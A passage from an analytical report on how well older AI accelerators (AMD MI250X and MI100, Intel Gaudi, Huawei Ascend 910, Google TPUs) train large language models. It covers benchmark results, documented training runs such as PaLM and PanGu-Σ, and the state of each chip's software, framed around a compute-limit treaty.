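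*A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators* (Emani, Foreman and colleagues, 2023) describes another comparison, run at Argonne National Laboratory. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on up to 64 Gaudi 2s, 64 A100s and four MI250s, a slightly slower version of the MI250X. They report scaling efficiency, which is a large system's speed as a share of the speed it would reach if a small system's speed grew in proportion to the number of chips.

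Scaling efficiency was 104 percent for Gaudi 2, 80 percent for the MI250 and 75.8 percent for the A100. Emani and colleagues attribute the high Gaudi figure to its software. A slow chip can still score well, because the measure only compares a system with a smaller version of itself. The baseline was one chip for Gaudi 2 and the MI250 but four for the A100. Emani and colleagues also had to use different batch sizes and number formats on different machines, and they say that a fair comparison is hard to achieve. The model is small enough to fit on a single Gaudi 2, so the test provides little evidence about splitting a large model across chips.

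There is even less evidence for the first-generation Gaudi. *Benchmarking and In-depth Performance Study of Large Language Models on Habana Gaudi* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested only one chip at a time. Gaudi has one engine for multiplying tables of numbers and a set of smaller cores for everything else. The engine reached 14.6 TFLOP/s in the test, less than a third of a TPU v2's rating, though the number format and software may explain some of the gap. The smaller cores were almost seven times slower than the engine.

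This imbalance matters for language models because only the smaller cores can perform softmax, a step in attention that turns scores into proportions. When Zhang and colleagues ran a single layer of a language model, softmax took up more than 80 percent of those cores' running time, and the multiplication engine repeatedly sat idle waiting for them.

### The Ascend 910 and the TPUs

Huawei published little about the speed of its first-generation Ascend 910. The main result is an MLPerf entry in which a cluster of 512 chips trained ResNet-50. The cluster was 32 percent faster than a similar cluster of Nvidia's V100s and achieved about 90 percent of the A100's score, according to TechInsights. Huawei ran the test itself, with its own MindSpore software.

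ResNet-50 is a poor stand-in for a large language model. It has about 25 million parameters, about 7,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so each chip can hold a complete copy. Each chip processes its own images, and the chips exchange one fairly small set of corrections at the end of each step. Training GPT-3 would take about 2,800 GB of memory, or at least 88 Ascend 910s for a single copy, and those chips would have to exchange results throughout every step. They have fast links only within groups of four, so they would probably spend much more of their time waiting for data.

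ResNet-50 also has no attention layers, so it avoids the imbalance that slowed Gaudi. It would hardly reveal the similar bottleneck that CSET suspects in the first Ascend 910.

Huawei's other published figures come from single chips. One Ascend 910 was 9 percent faster than a V100 at training ResNet-50 and about 25 percent faster at training the smaller version of BERT. The BERT result is mildly encouraging because BERT uses attention, but the V100 dates from 2017 and the Ascend's rated speed is at least twice as high.

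Google's TPUs have a stronger record. In MLPerf's 2020 round, Google trained ResNet-50 on 4,096 TPU v3s in under 30 seconds. Google later reported that TPU v4 systems were 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as A100 systems of similar size on MLPerf tasks, although the TPU v4's rated speed is 12 percent lower than the A100's. Rated speed therefore understates the TPU v4's training performance relative to the A100, while overstating the MI250X's.

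In late 2021 Google also entered two large language models of its own choosing, with 200 and 480 billion parameters, on 1,024 and 2,048 TPU v4s. It reported a utilization of about 63 percent, far above any result on the MI250X or Gaudi 2. Google designed the chips, network, software and models together, so another owner of the same hardware might not get close to that figure.

### How speed falls as systems grow

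All these systems lose speed per chip as they grow, but at different rates. The table shows each large system's speed per chip as a share of the small system's. All the figures except Gaudi 2's come from Singh and colleagues, who used larger models on the larger systems.

| Chip | From | To | Speed per chip retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 256 | 4,096 | 88% |
| MI250X | 256 | 16,384 | 54% |
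| Gaudi 2 | 384 | 1,024 | 86% |
| A100 | 512 | 4,096 | 96% |
| H100 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 77% |

The H100 lost more than the MI250X did at a comparable size, so the decline isn't peculiar to old chips. The H100s and MI250Xs in these tests had similar connections between servers. A faster chip finishes its share of the arithmetic sooner and then waits for the network, so slower chips are easier to keep busy.

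Google's later TPU v5e apparently stayed at 45 percent of its rated speed on more than 50,000 chips. But Singh and colleagues list a batch of 417 million tokens for that test, about 26 times the largest that Dash and colleagues knew of being used to train an open model. Training with a batch that large would be of little use to someone who wanted a good model.

The range up to a few thousand chips matters most for a covert reserve, and the efficiency lost to scaling is modest in that range. With a network like Frontier's, a state with 4,096 MI250Xs would lose far more to the chip's own inefficiency than to the size of the system. Relative to its chips' rated speed, Huawei's eight-chip server has 25 to 40 percent less bandwidth to other servers than a Frontier server, depending on the version of the Ascend 910. An Ascend cluster might therefore start to lose efficiency at a smaller size, but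 there seems to be no public scaling test on a large language model that would settle this.

### Missing tests

The MI100 has the least public data, with apparently no speed test on a large language model at any number of chips. Results from the MI250X are a weak substitute, because the MI100 runs at half speed in bf16, the format Singh and colleagues chose for its stability. If it reached the same 27 to 31 percent of peak as the MI250X, an MI100 would deliver 25 to 29 TFLOP/s in bf16, and older software could reduce that further.

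Huawei's benchmarks for the first-generation Ascend 910 cover only ResNet-50 and BERT. Anyone estimating the chip's speed on large models has to infer it from models that developers trained on it, where interruptions and choices about the model also affect the measured speed.

New benchmark results may never fill these gaps. Chipmakers enter MLPerf to sell current products, and the tests have since changed. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* describes a newer test based on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. Just holding one copy of that model would take over 200 chips with 32 GB of memory each.

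Even the good tests, such as ten steps on Frontier or one to five hours on Gaudi 2, are too short to show how often chips fail in a long training run or how much work a team loses each time it restarts. Most of these teams also tested chips that were still fairly new and could get help from the maker's engineers. A state secretly running the same chips years later would probably not have that help.

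## Language models trained to completion on these chips

Unlike short speed tests, finished training runs can reveal faults that appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and they produce a model that its developers can test. Developers have published such runs for TPU v3 and v4, the MI250X, Gaudi 2 and the first-generation Ascend 910. There seem to be none of any size for the MI100 or Gaudi 1.

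Hardly any of the published accounts give every figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* reports that papers often omit the compute, so most of the totals below come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For scale, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit each run to 10²⁴ operations.

### Google's TPUs

Google's subsidiary DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on TPU v3s at the end of 2020. Its parameters and optimizer data took up about 2,750 GB, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Each of a TPU v3's two cores has only about 16 GB of memory, so DeepMind split the model across the chips of each 1,024-chip pod and put different groups of layers in different pods. Because the links within a pod are fast, splitting the work there added only about 10 percent overhead.

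Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, using four pods for 920 hours, or 38 days. Training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, 30 percent of what the chips could have done in that time at their rated speed. At the same pace, these 2018 chips would have reached the draft treaty's limit in about 76 days.

PaLM, which Google announced in 2022, has 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The training ran on 6,144 TPU v4s for 1,200 hours and on half as many for another 336 hours, or 64 days in total. Chip utilization was 46 percent while the job was running normally, but averaged only about 30 percent over the full 64 days, which included downtime and repeated steps. The model's error jumped suddenly about 20 times, and each time the team went back to an earlier saved copy and skipped some of the data.

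#### Goodput

Goodput measures this kind of lost time. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, defines it as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the total time the job takes. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a system that spends 10 percent of its time recovering from errors makes 90 percent of the progress it would make in normal operation. Goodput is separate from utilization, so chips that run without interruption at 30 percent of their rated speed still have a goodput of 100 percent.

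Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on TPU v4s in several data centers and raised goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, from 85 to 97 percent. Most training jobs periodically save a copy of the model to storage. When a chip fails, the job reloads the last copy and repeats the work done since then. For Gemini, Google kept extra copies in the machines' memory, so the job could recover almost immediately from an intact copy. It also kept a few 64-chip racks in each pod as spares.

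Some faults are harder to notice because a chip can return a wrong answer without reporting an error. Google expected these silent errors to affect Gemini's training every week or two. To find the faulty chips, its engineers repeated computations exactly and compared the results, and they tested idle machines.

Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini Ultra, its token count or how long it trained. Epoch AI says that Google trained it on more chips than the 16,384 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which would mean more than four full pods. Gemini Ultra was a leading model for its time, scoring 90.04 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 89.8 percent for human experts and 86.4 percent for the best earlier model. Google also trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on TPU v4 pods, according to *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024).

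A secret operator would probably not reach 97 percent goodput without Google's recovery software and staff. Even Google reported only 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on larger systems of newer chips. But failures rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so a reserve of a few thousand TPUs would break down less often than Gemini 2.5's systems.

Bugs could be a bigger problem for such an operator than breakdowns. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) warns that a network usually still learns fairly well when its training software contains a mistake. A team with nothing to compare its model against could finish a run without realizing the model was worse than it should be.

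### AMD's MI250X

*FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) describes seven Finnish language models trained on LUMI with up to 192 servers, or 768 MI250Xs. The largest model has 13.3 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Error fell steadily in all seven runs and ended lower for the larger models. The team had only 38 billion tokens of Finnish, even after counting its best sources more than once, so it trained the models on the same text about eight times. That probably limited the models' quality more than the chips did.

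The team also continued training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model about as large as GPT-3. Training one copy of a model that size requires splitting it across at least 22 MI250Xs, so this run tested whether the chips could do that outside a benchmark.

Later models on LUMI used far more compute. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained OLMo 7B on about 2.5 trillion tokens with up to 1,024 MI250Xs, and released it in 2024. As a check, it trained the same model on Nvidia's A100s, and the two versions performed almost identically, which is good evidence that the choice of chip affects training speed but not the quality of the model. Training Poro 34B, a Finnish and English model from the company Silo AI and the University of Turku, took about 2 × 10²³ operations on 512 MI250Xs.

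TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, is one of the largest 2025 models trained on these chips. It has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens using 768 MI250Xs. Training took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the draft treaty's limit.

Smaller runs can be more informative about speed, because their authors sometimes report the exact time. *Register Always Matters* (2025) covers 19 models that researchers trained to compare types of web text. Each has about 1.8 billion parameters and took 84 hours on 64 MI250Xs to process 100 billion tokens:

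6 × 1.82 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ operations

1.1 × 10²¹ ÷ (64 chips × 302,400 seconds) ≈ 56 TFLOP/s per chip

56 ÷ 383 (the chip's rated speed) ≈ 15 percent

This is about half the 27 to 31 percent that the AxoNN team's tests imply for systems of up to 4,096 chips, once repeated work is excluded. The small model may explain part of the gap, because it gives each chip little arithmetic to do between data exchanges. But these researchers were studying text, not trying to set speed records, so their figure may be closer to what an ordinary team would get.

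The chips are still in use. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports training on 64 of LUMI's MI250Xs, and *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) describes training models that read text rather than write it on 32 of them. Expertise has also spread beyond AMD. An AMD employee co-wrote the FinGPT paper, but *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes another model trained on LUMI, thanks Luukkonen, an academic, for the version of the training software that runs on AMD's chips.

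### Intel's Gaudi 2

In the longest documented run on Gaudi 2, an experiment with 8-bit numbers, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the design of Meta's Llama 2 on 256 chips. The run, described in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, used up to 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10²² operations. That would take about 19 days at the speed of Intel's first MLPerf entry, which used 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit version was up to 34 percent faster.

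Training went well for about 200 billion tokens, and then the model's error shot up. The cause was a step called SwiGLU, which multiplies two values computed from the same input with separate sets of parameters. Over a long run, some pairs of these sets grew larger and more alike, until the product rose with the square of the input. Occasionally it became too large for an 8-bit number. The software made this worse by setting the scale for each batch based on earlier batches, so the scale did not account for a sudden spike.

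Keeping the output of this one step in 16 bits solved the problem, and the training curve for that version extends to 2 trillion tokens. To avoid losing speed, Fishman and colleagues also developed a version that shrinks the values before converting them to 8 bits, then enlarges them again. In their tests, the resulting model did about as well as one trained in 16 bits.

The 8-bit number format caused the failure, not the chip, and the 16-bit run did not have the problem. No short test could have revealed it. Earlier published work on 8-bit training had stopped at 100 billion tokens, about half as many as this run had processed when it failed. A state that estimated its reserve's capacity from 8-bit speeds might discover such a problem only weeks into a run.

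*FP4 All the Way* reports another 7-billion-parameter model trained on 256 Gaudi 2s, using 4-bit numbers. The researchers presumably simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, since the chip has no 4-bit mode. Neither project tested Gaudi 2 on a model too large to fit on a few servers.

### PanGu-α on the first Ascend 910

Huawei has published two very large models trained on the first-generation Ascend 910. The earlier one, PanGu-α, is a mostly Chinese-language model with 207 billion parameters that Huawei built with Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, *PanGu-α*, 2021).

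The model's parameters alone took up about 750 GB, and each chip had 32 GB of memory. The team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and assigned each group to one server, which split each layer across its eight chips. One copy of the model therefore occupied 128 chips, and the run used 2,048 chips to hold 16 copies, each processing different text. Because the fast links join only four Ascend 910s, some of the exchanges within each layer presumably used slower connections.

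PanGu-α trained for 260,000 steps. Halfway through, the team cut the number of chips from 2,048 to 1,024 because it wanted the rest for other experiments. Zeng and colleagues report no hardware faults, but they don't give the training time either, so utilization can't be calculated.

Even the number of tokens is uncertain. The team collected about 258 billion tokens of text. According to its table of sources, it trained the model on some sources several times and on only part of others, for a total of about 318 billion tokens. But the table is inconsistent. Public datasets make up 10 percent of the training text according to one column and about 30 percent according to another.

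*Yuan 1.0* (2021), a report on a rival Chinese model, gives a much lower estimate. It puts PanGu-α's training at 796.3 petaFLOP-days, where one petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The estimate assumes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the chips repeated part of their work to save memory. Working backwards:

796.3 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.9 × 10²² operations

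6.9 × 10²² ÷ (8 × 207 billion) ≈ 42 billion tokens

Without the repeated work, the useful total is about 5.2 × 10²² operations, a sixth of what GPT-3 took. With 318 billion tokens, that total would be about 3.9 × 10²³. The lower estimate seems more likely. Zeng and colleagues call the model under-trained because its error was still falling when training ended. Its final error was also only slightly lower than that of their 13-billion-parameter version (2.49 compared with 2.58).

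If the Ascends ran at 30 percent utilization, the lower total would have taken about five days and the higher one about five weeks. PanGu-α is good evidence that 2,048 Ascend 910s can work together on a model larger than GPT-3, but weak evidence that they can do so for long.

There is also little evidence about the large model's quality. Zeng and colleagues ran standard language tests only on the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. They report that the full model predicted text better than the smaller ones, and they show samples of its writing. They considered about 90 percent of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but admit that its longer answers contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. In a comparison in *Yuan 1.0*, PanGu-α does badly at answering questions, but most of the scores listed for it match those of the 13-billion-parameter version.

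### PanGu-Σ and its trillion parameters

*PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Huawei model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on 329 billion tokens with only 512 Ascend 910s. The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so its training took about 80 times fewer operations than the 2.1 × 10²⁴ given by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That higher figure would have been more than twice the draft treaty's limit.

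#### How the experts work

PanGu-Σ has 40 layers. The lower 32 are ordinary layers that process every token with all their parameters. In each of the top eight, the team replaced one large block with 640 alternative versions of it, called experts, and each token goes through just one of them. The published dimensions account for nearly all of the model's parameters:

2 × 5,120 × 20,480 ≈ 210 million parameters per expert

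210 million × 640 experts × 8 layers ≈ 1.07 trillion parameters

A token therefore meets about 13 billion parameters on its way through the model, as many as in the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α, from which the team copied its starting values. The compute follows from that number:

6 × 13.1 billion × 329 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

This is about half of PanGu-α's likely total and close to the largest FinGPT model's. It excludes the compute already used to train the smaller PanGu-α.

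Most models with experts include a small trained router that picks an expert for each token. Routers can send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips while others wait. Ren and colleagues instead used a fixed table, filled at random before training. The type of text, such as Chinese, English or computer code, determines which of 40 groups of experts is used, and the table assigns each word or word piece to one of the 16 experts in that group.

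The table needs no training and helps spread the work evenly. It also reduces network traffic, because tokens move only between chips that hold experts for the same type of text. However, the choice of expert doesn't depend on context, so in a given layer and type of text, an ambiguous word like "bank" goes to the same expert whether it refers to a river or to money.

#### How 512 chips held the model

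Training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Ren and colleagues estimated that working data would bring the total to more than 32 TB, which would require over 1,000 Ascend 910s, but they had 512 chips with a combined 16 TB.

They moved the optimizer's data into the ordinary memory of the 64 servers, which had about 750 GB each, or 48 TB in total. The servers' processors then updated the parameters. This made everything fit, but training became unacceptably slow because the chips and servers had to exchange a trillion parameters over slow connections at every step.

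Each batch of text activates only some of the experts, so the system avoided this by copying only those to the chips. The chips computed the corrections and sent them back, and the servers updated only the experts in use. If a tenth of the experts are active, the work falls to roughly a tenth. Together with other improvements, this made training 6.3 times as fast.

#### Checking the duration

Ren and colleagues report a speed of 69,905 tokens per second and a duration of about 100 days. These figures don't match:

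329 billion ÷ 69,905 ≈ 4.7 million seconds ≈ 54 days

Over 100 days, the average speed would have been about 38,000 tokens per second, or 54 percent of the reported figure. The reported speed corresponds to exactly 7.5 seconds per batch of 524,288 tokens, so it is probably the speed of a typical step rather than the average for the whole run.

Failures may account for some of the missing 46 days. Each saved copy of the model took up 10 TB, and uploading all its parts at once overloaded the network and crashed the training until the team staggered the uploads. The last phase of training, which used all 640 experts per layer, may also have been slower, but it can hardly explain the whole gap. If the four main types of text went through once at full speed, that would require the remaining 25 billion tokens to have run at about a twelfth of that speed. PaLM's average speed was also about a third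 below its normal running speed, so a large gap is not unusual.

The chips did useful arithmetic very slowly. At the reported speed, each one delivered about 11 TFLOP/s, or 3 to 4 percent of its rating. Over 100 days, they averaged about 6 TFLOP/s each, or roughly 2 percent. Eight H100s at 40 percent utilization could have done the same arithmetic in 95 days, although they would have needed some other way to store the model.

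An Ascend 910 may be able to do better than 4 percent. Much of the loss probably came from training such a large model on so few chips, and an ordinary model of 13 billion parameters would have avoided most of the traffic between the chips and the servers. PanGu-Σ shows that a state with few chips can store a huge model and keep training it for months. A treaty body that judged such a run by its parameter count would greatly overestimate the compute used.

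#### How good the model was

On 16 Chinese-language tests, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6, compared with 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, an earlier Chinese model with 260 billion parameters, and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. The lead over PanGu-α is partly due to easier questions. In three of the tests, PanGu-Σ could choose the missing word from those in the passage, whereas PanGu-α had to produce the word unaided. Without these three tests, the lead shrinks from 16 points to about 11.

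PanGu-Σ's absolute scores were modest even for 2023. It scored 46 to 51 percent on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where random guessing would get 33 percent.

### Later Pangu models

Two newer Huawei models have names similar to PanGu-α's, but Huawei trained them on later generations of Ascend chips, after years of work on its software. Anyone who attributed their results to the first Ascend 910, from 2019, would overestimate what a stock of those chips could do. Pangu Ultra (Yin et al., 2025) has 135 billion parameters, all active for every token, and Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, around 200 times PanGu-α's likely total. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilization, with results comparable to those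 of DeepSeek's R1.

### The runs side by side

The table gives the main figures. Compute totals are estimates of useful operations, without repeated work.

| Model | Chips | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Duration | Operations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 280 | 300 | 38 days | 5.0 × 10²³ | Small memory per chip |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4, then 3,072 | 540 | 780 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Sudden jumps in error |
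| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Over 16,384 TPU v4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Silent chip errors |
| FinGPT, largest | Up to 768 MI250X | 13.3 | 300 | Unclear | 2.4 × 10²² | Too little Finnish text |
| OLMo 7B | Up to 1,024 MI250X | 7 | 2,500 | Unclear | 1.0 × 10²³ | Unclear |
| TildeOpen | 768 MI250X | 30 | 2,000 | Unclear | 3.6 × 10²³ | Unclear |
| Fishman and colleagues' model | 256 Gaudi 2 | 7 | Up to 2,000 | Unclear | 8.4 × 10²² | Failure of 8-bit training |
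| PanGu-α | 2,048 Ascend 910, then 1,024 | 207 | About 42 | Unreported | 5.2 × 10²² | Under-training |
| PanGu-Σ | 512 Ascend 910 | 1,085 (13 active) | 329 | About 100 days | 2.6 × 10²² | Storage and slow connections |

Only the TPU v4 has a documented run above 10²⁴ operations. The other chips' totals are lower partly because universities and small companies had limited time on LUMI, and Intel's researchers wanted to test a number format. Huawei's two Ascend 910 models together probably took less than 10²³ operations. That total is harder to explain this way, since Huawei controlled thousands of the chips and had good reason to show what they could do.

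### What goes unpublished

These runs are a biased sample, because teams rarely write papers about training runs that fail. Outsiders tend to hear of such failures through the press, if at all. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) links to a 2025 news report that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips after repeatedly failing to train a model on Huawei's. That case concerns newer Ascend chips, but similar failures on the first generation could easily have gone unreported.

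Published accounts also leave out much of the trouble in successful runs. PanGu-Σ's missing 46 days can be calculated only because Ren and colleagues reported the speed, token count and duration. Most teams report fewer figures. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the number and type of chips for PanGu-α and Google's T5, which trained on 1,024 TPU v3s, but gives no training time for either.

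The chipmakers' involvement adds to the bias. Google's own staff trained all three TPU models, and Huawei's engineers wrote both the PanGu reports and the software behind them. Most of the 8-bit Gaudi study's authors work for Intel. These people could fix faults at any level, from the model down to the chip. LUMI is the main exception, since its later users seem to have managed with help from other academics. The 15 percent utilization in the 2025 study shows how much performance can drop when speed isn't the goal.

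Some successful training runs also go undisclosed. Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found no information about the training chips for over 40 percent. Zhipu AI was the only prominent lab whose use of Ascend chips they could confirm from official documents, and some announcements exist only in Chinese. According to the same study, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the model that PanGu-Σ narrowly beat, was partly trained on Ascends. The published record therefore cannot set an upper limit on what Chinese developers have already done with the first Ascend 910, and it would not include a government's secret projects.

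## How usable the software is today

To repeat any of these training runs in 2026, a state would need software that still runs on the chips. AMD continues to support the MI100 and MI250X, and Google still offers software for TPU v2 to v4. Gaudi's prospects are worse because Intel has turned to other designs. Huawei is still developing its Ascend software, but probably for its newer chips.

### From a line of code to the chip

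Developers write training programs in a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, which lets them describe a model in ordinary Python. The framework records each operation and computes how to adjust the parameters. Lower layers of software handle the details of the chip.

A compiler translates the operations into the chip's own instructions. Jouppi and colleagues explain that on a TPU, the compiler must also plan every transfer of data between HBM and the small memory next to the arithmetic units. Some other chips have caches that handle these transfers automatically.

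A good compiler also merges operations, which engineers call fusion. Suppose a TPU v4 has to add two long lists of 16-bit numbers. For each addition, it reads four bytes from HBM and writes two, and its memory can move 1.2 trillion bytes per second:

1.2 trillion ÷ 6 = 0.2 trillion additions per second

0.2 TFLOP/s ÷ 275 TFLOP/s (the chip's rated speed) ≈ 0.07 percent

If the compiler merges the addition with the multiplication before it, the chip can add the numbers while they are still in its small memory, which avoids most of this traffic.

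Compilers don't always find the fastest method, so programmers hand-write some routines, called kernels, for the heaviest work, such as multiplying large matrices and computing attention. A communication library exchanges results between chips. At the lowest level, a driver lets the operating system find the chip and send it work, and firmware stored on the device starts it up.

A chip is useless without a driver. Without a compiler that supports the chip, nobody can run new programs on it, although programs compiled earlier may still work. A missing kernel is less serious, since the program can often use a slower routine instead. Without a communication library, each server would have to train alone. On its own, a Huawei server with eight first-generation Ascend 910s has 256 GB of memory, enough to train a model with at most 16 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

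| Layer | Google TPU | AMD | Intel Gaudi | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow | PyTorch with Intel's plug-in | MindSpore, or PyTorch with Huawei's adapter |
| Compiler | XLA | ROCm's compiler | Intel's graph compiler | Part of CANN |
| Kernels | Generated by XLA or written in Pallas | rocBLAS, MIOpen and others | Intel's kernel library | Part of CANN |
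| Communication library | Part of Google's TPU software | RCCL | HCCL (Habana's) | HCCL (Huawei's) |

The two libraries called HCCL are unrelated.

### Google's TPUs

XLA has been the compiler for every training TPU since v2, but the frameworks above it have changed. Early users wrote their programs in TensorFlow, and today JAX is the main way to program TPUs, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google Cloud's *TPU software versions* still lists a ready-made environment for running PyTorch or JAX on "v4 and older" chips. The newest TensorFlow version it lists is 2.18, while AMD's current software supports 2.21. Anyone with an old TensorFlow program may therefore have to keep using an old version or rewrite the program in JAX.

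Google doesn't seem to have set an end date for its older TPUs. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, which run from late 2018 to June 2026, contain no retirement notice for TPU v2, v3 or v4. According to JAX's *Change log*, the six JAX releases between April and September 2026 dropped support for older versions of Python and the mathematics library NumPy, but not for any generation of TPU. Google also maintains stream executor, an older interface for TPU v2 to v4 that its v5 chips can't use.

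The chips' design makes this support fairly easy to provide. Jouppi and colleagues write that a block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU up to 2025's Ironwood. Later generations mostly have larger versions of the same parts, or more of them, so much of the software work for a new chip can also benefit the old ones.

A program compiled for one TPU generation won't run on another. Each TPU v2 instruction is 322 bits long, and Ironwood's are more than 50 percent longer. Google saw no need to make new chips run old instructions, because developers can recompile their programs. Recompiling for an old chip works only as long as the compiler still supports it. The part of the compiler that produces code for each chip is in libtpu, a file Google distributes without its source code. If Google removed TPU v2 support from libtpu, outsiders could keep using an earlier copy but would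 find it very hard to add the support back.

Old training programs also stop working as JAX changes. In April 2026, JAX removed the original code behind pmap, a function that many older programs use to spread work over several chips. pmap still exists but now runs on newer code. JAX's *Pallas Changelog* records similar removals in the language for writing TPU kernels. In September 2026, for example, JAX deleted a function for multiplying matrices, so a kernel that used it needs a small edit to run on the latest version.

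A 2022 exchange between developers, reproduced by Lightrun, shows how awkward such changes can be. JAX 0.2.16 couldn't find a working TPU because it expected Google's standard machine image to include libtpu, which Google had since removed. A developer suggested a one-line setting that told JAX where to look. One user couldn't solve the problem by upgrading JAX, because the program they wanted to run, which adapts the language model GPT-J, didn't work with newer versions.

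### AMD's MI100 and MI250X

ROCm is AMD's collection of drivers, compilers and libraries for its accelerators. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) includes the MI100 and the MI200 series, to which the MI250X belongs. In the compiler, the MI100 is called gfx908 and the MI200 series is called gfx90a. A library of kernels usually contains separate machine code for each design. If its developers leave out the gfx908 code, the library may fail on an MI100 even though the driver and compiler still support the chip.

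AMD was still willing to spend effort on the MI100, a chip from 2020, when it moved ROCm to a new build system called TheRock during 2026. It had to add chips to the new system as it went, which gave it a good opportunity to drop the MI100, but AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.12.0 release notes* list the chip among the additions.

Newer chips get most of the improvements. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) describe faster sparse-matrix routines for the MI300 and MI350 series, and new multiplication functions that work only on those and other recent chips. None of these is essential for training an ordinary language model, but the gap between older and newer chips will probably grow with each release. AMD lists PyTorch 2.13 to 2.15 as compatible with ROCm 10.2.0 but doesn't break the list down by chip, so a particular PyTorch feature could still lack a kernel for the MI100 (gfx908).

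The driver and firmware also have to be compatible with the ROCm version. ROCm 10.2.0 works with 12 versions of AMD's driver but requires particular firmware. The MI100's required firmware hasn't changed since AMD's *ROCm 7.2.0 release notes*, but the MI250X's minimum has apparently risen from version 47 to version 50. AMD relies on server makers and infrastructure providers to distribute the firmware, so an operator who wanted the latest ROCm might need help from the company that built the machine.

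Programs written for Nvidia's chips are relatively easy to move to AMD's because AMD designed its programming system to look very similar to CUDA, Nvidia's system. EESSI, a European project that distributes scientific software, describes a tool called HIPIFY that converts CUDA code automatically. The converted program still needs tuning. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI100 and MI250X use groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 may leave half of an AMD group idle.

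### Intel's Gaudi

Gaudi's software connects to PyTorch through a plug-in. The driver is part of the standard Linux kernel, but Intel hasn't published the full source code of the compiler that turns a model into Gaudi instructions. In 2025, the software was good enough for Fishman and colleagues to train a model on 2 trillion tokens with Gaudi 2 chips.

Intel doesn't plan to continue the Gaudi line. *Intel Gaudi's third and final hurrah is an AI accelerator* described Gaudi 3 as the last of its kind in 2024. Intel meant to follow it with a graphics chip called Falcon Shores, but decided in January 2025 not to sell it. Later that year, Intel announced Crescent Island, a graphics chip for running finished models. Work on outside software has also moved toward Intel's graphics chips, for which JAX added several mathematical routines in September 2026.

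Intel has a reason to support both Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 for some time, because Gaudi 3 customers still need updates and the two chips have similar designs. The first-generation Gaudi is older and outsiders know little about it, so an owner would probably have to rely on an older release of Intel's software, with little hope of fixing a compiler fault without Intel's help.

### Huawei's Ascend 910

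Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which includes the compiler, the kernels and the software that runs them on the chip. Developers can use Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, on top of CANN, or ordinary PyTorch with an adapter that passes each operation to CANN. The adapter saves them from rewriting their programs, but every operation still needs a CANN kernel that works on their chip.

A kernel written for the second-generation Ascend 910B may not suit the first generation. The 910B has a second vector unit in each core and a much larger on-chip memory. Programmers tune kernels by splitting the data into blocks that just fit in that memory, so a block sized for the 910B could be much too big for the older chip. At best, someone has to choose new block sizes, but a kernel that uses both vector units may need a different structure.

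The number format can also be an obstacle. Many current training programs use BF16 by default, but the first Ascend 910, from 2019, apparently has no native BF16 mode. Switching to FP16 means adding safeguards against numbers that grow too large. For these reasons, a program's claim to "support Ascend" is weak evidence that it will run on the 2019 chip.

Huawei trained PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ on its first-generation AI chips with MindSpore, in 2021 and 2023. The safest option for an owner of those chips may therefore be the software Huawei used then, which supported one run of about 100 days, though at very low utilization. Moving a modern PyTorch program to the same chips would be riskier.

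#### DeepSeek's failed training run

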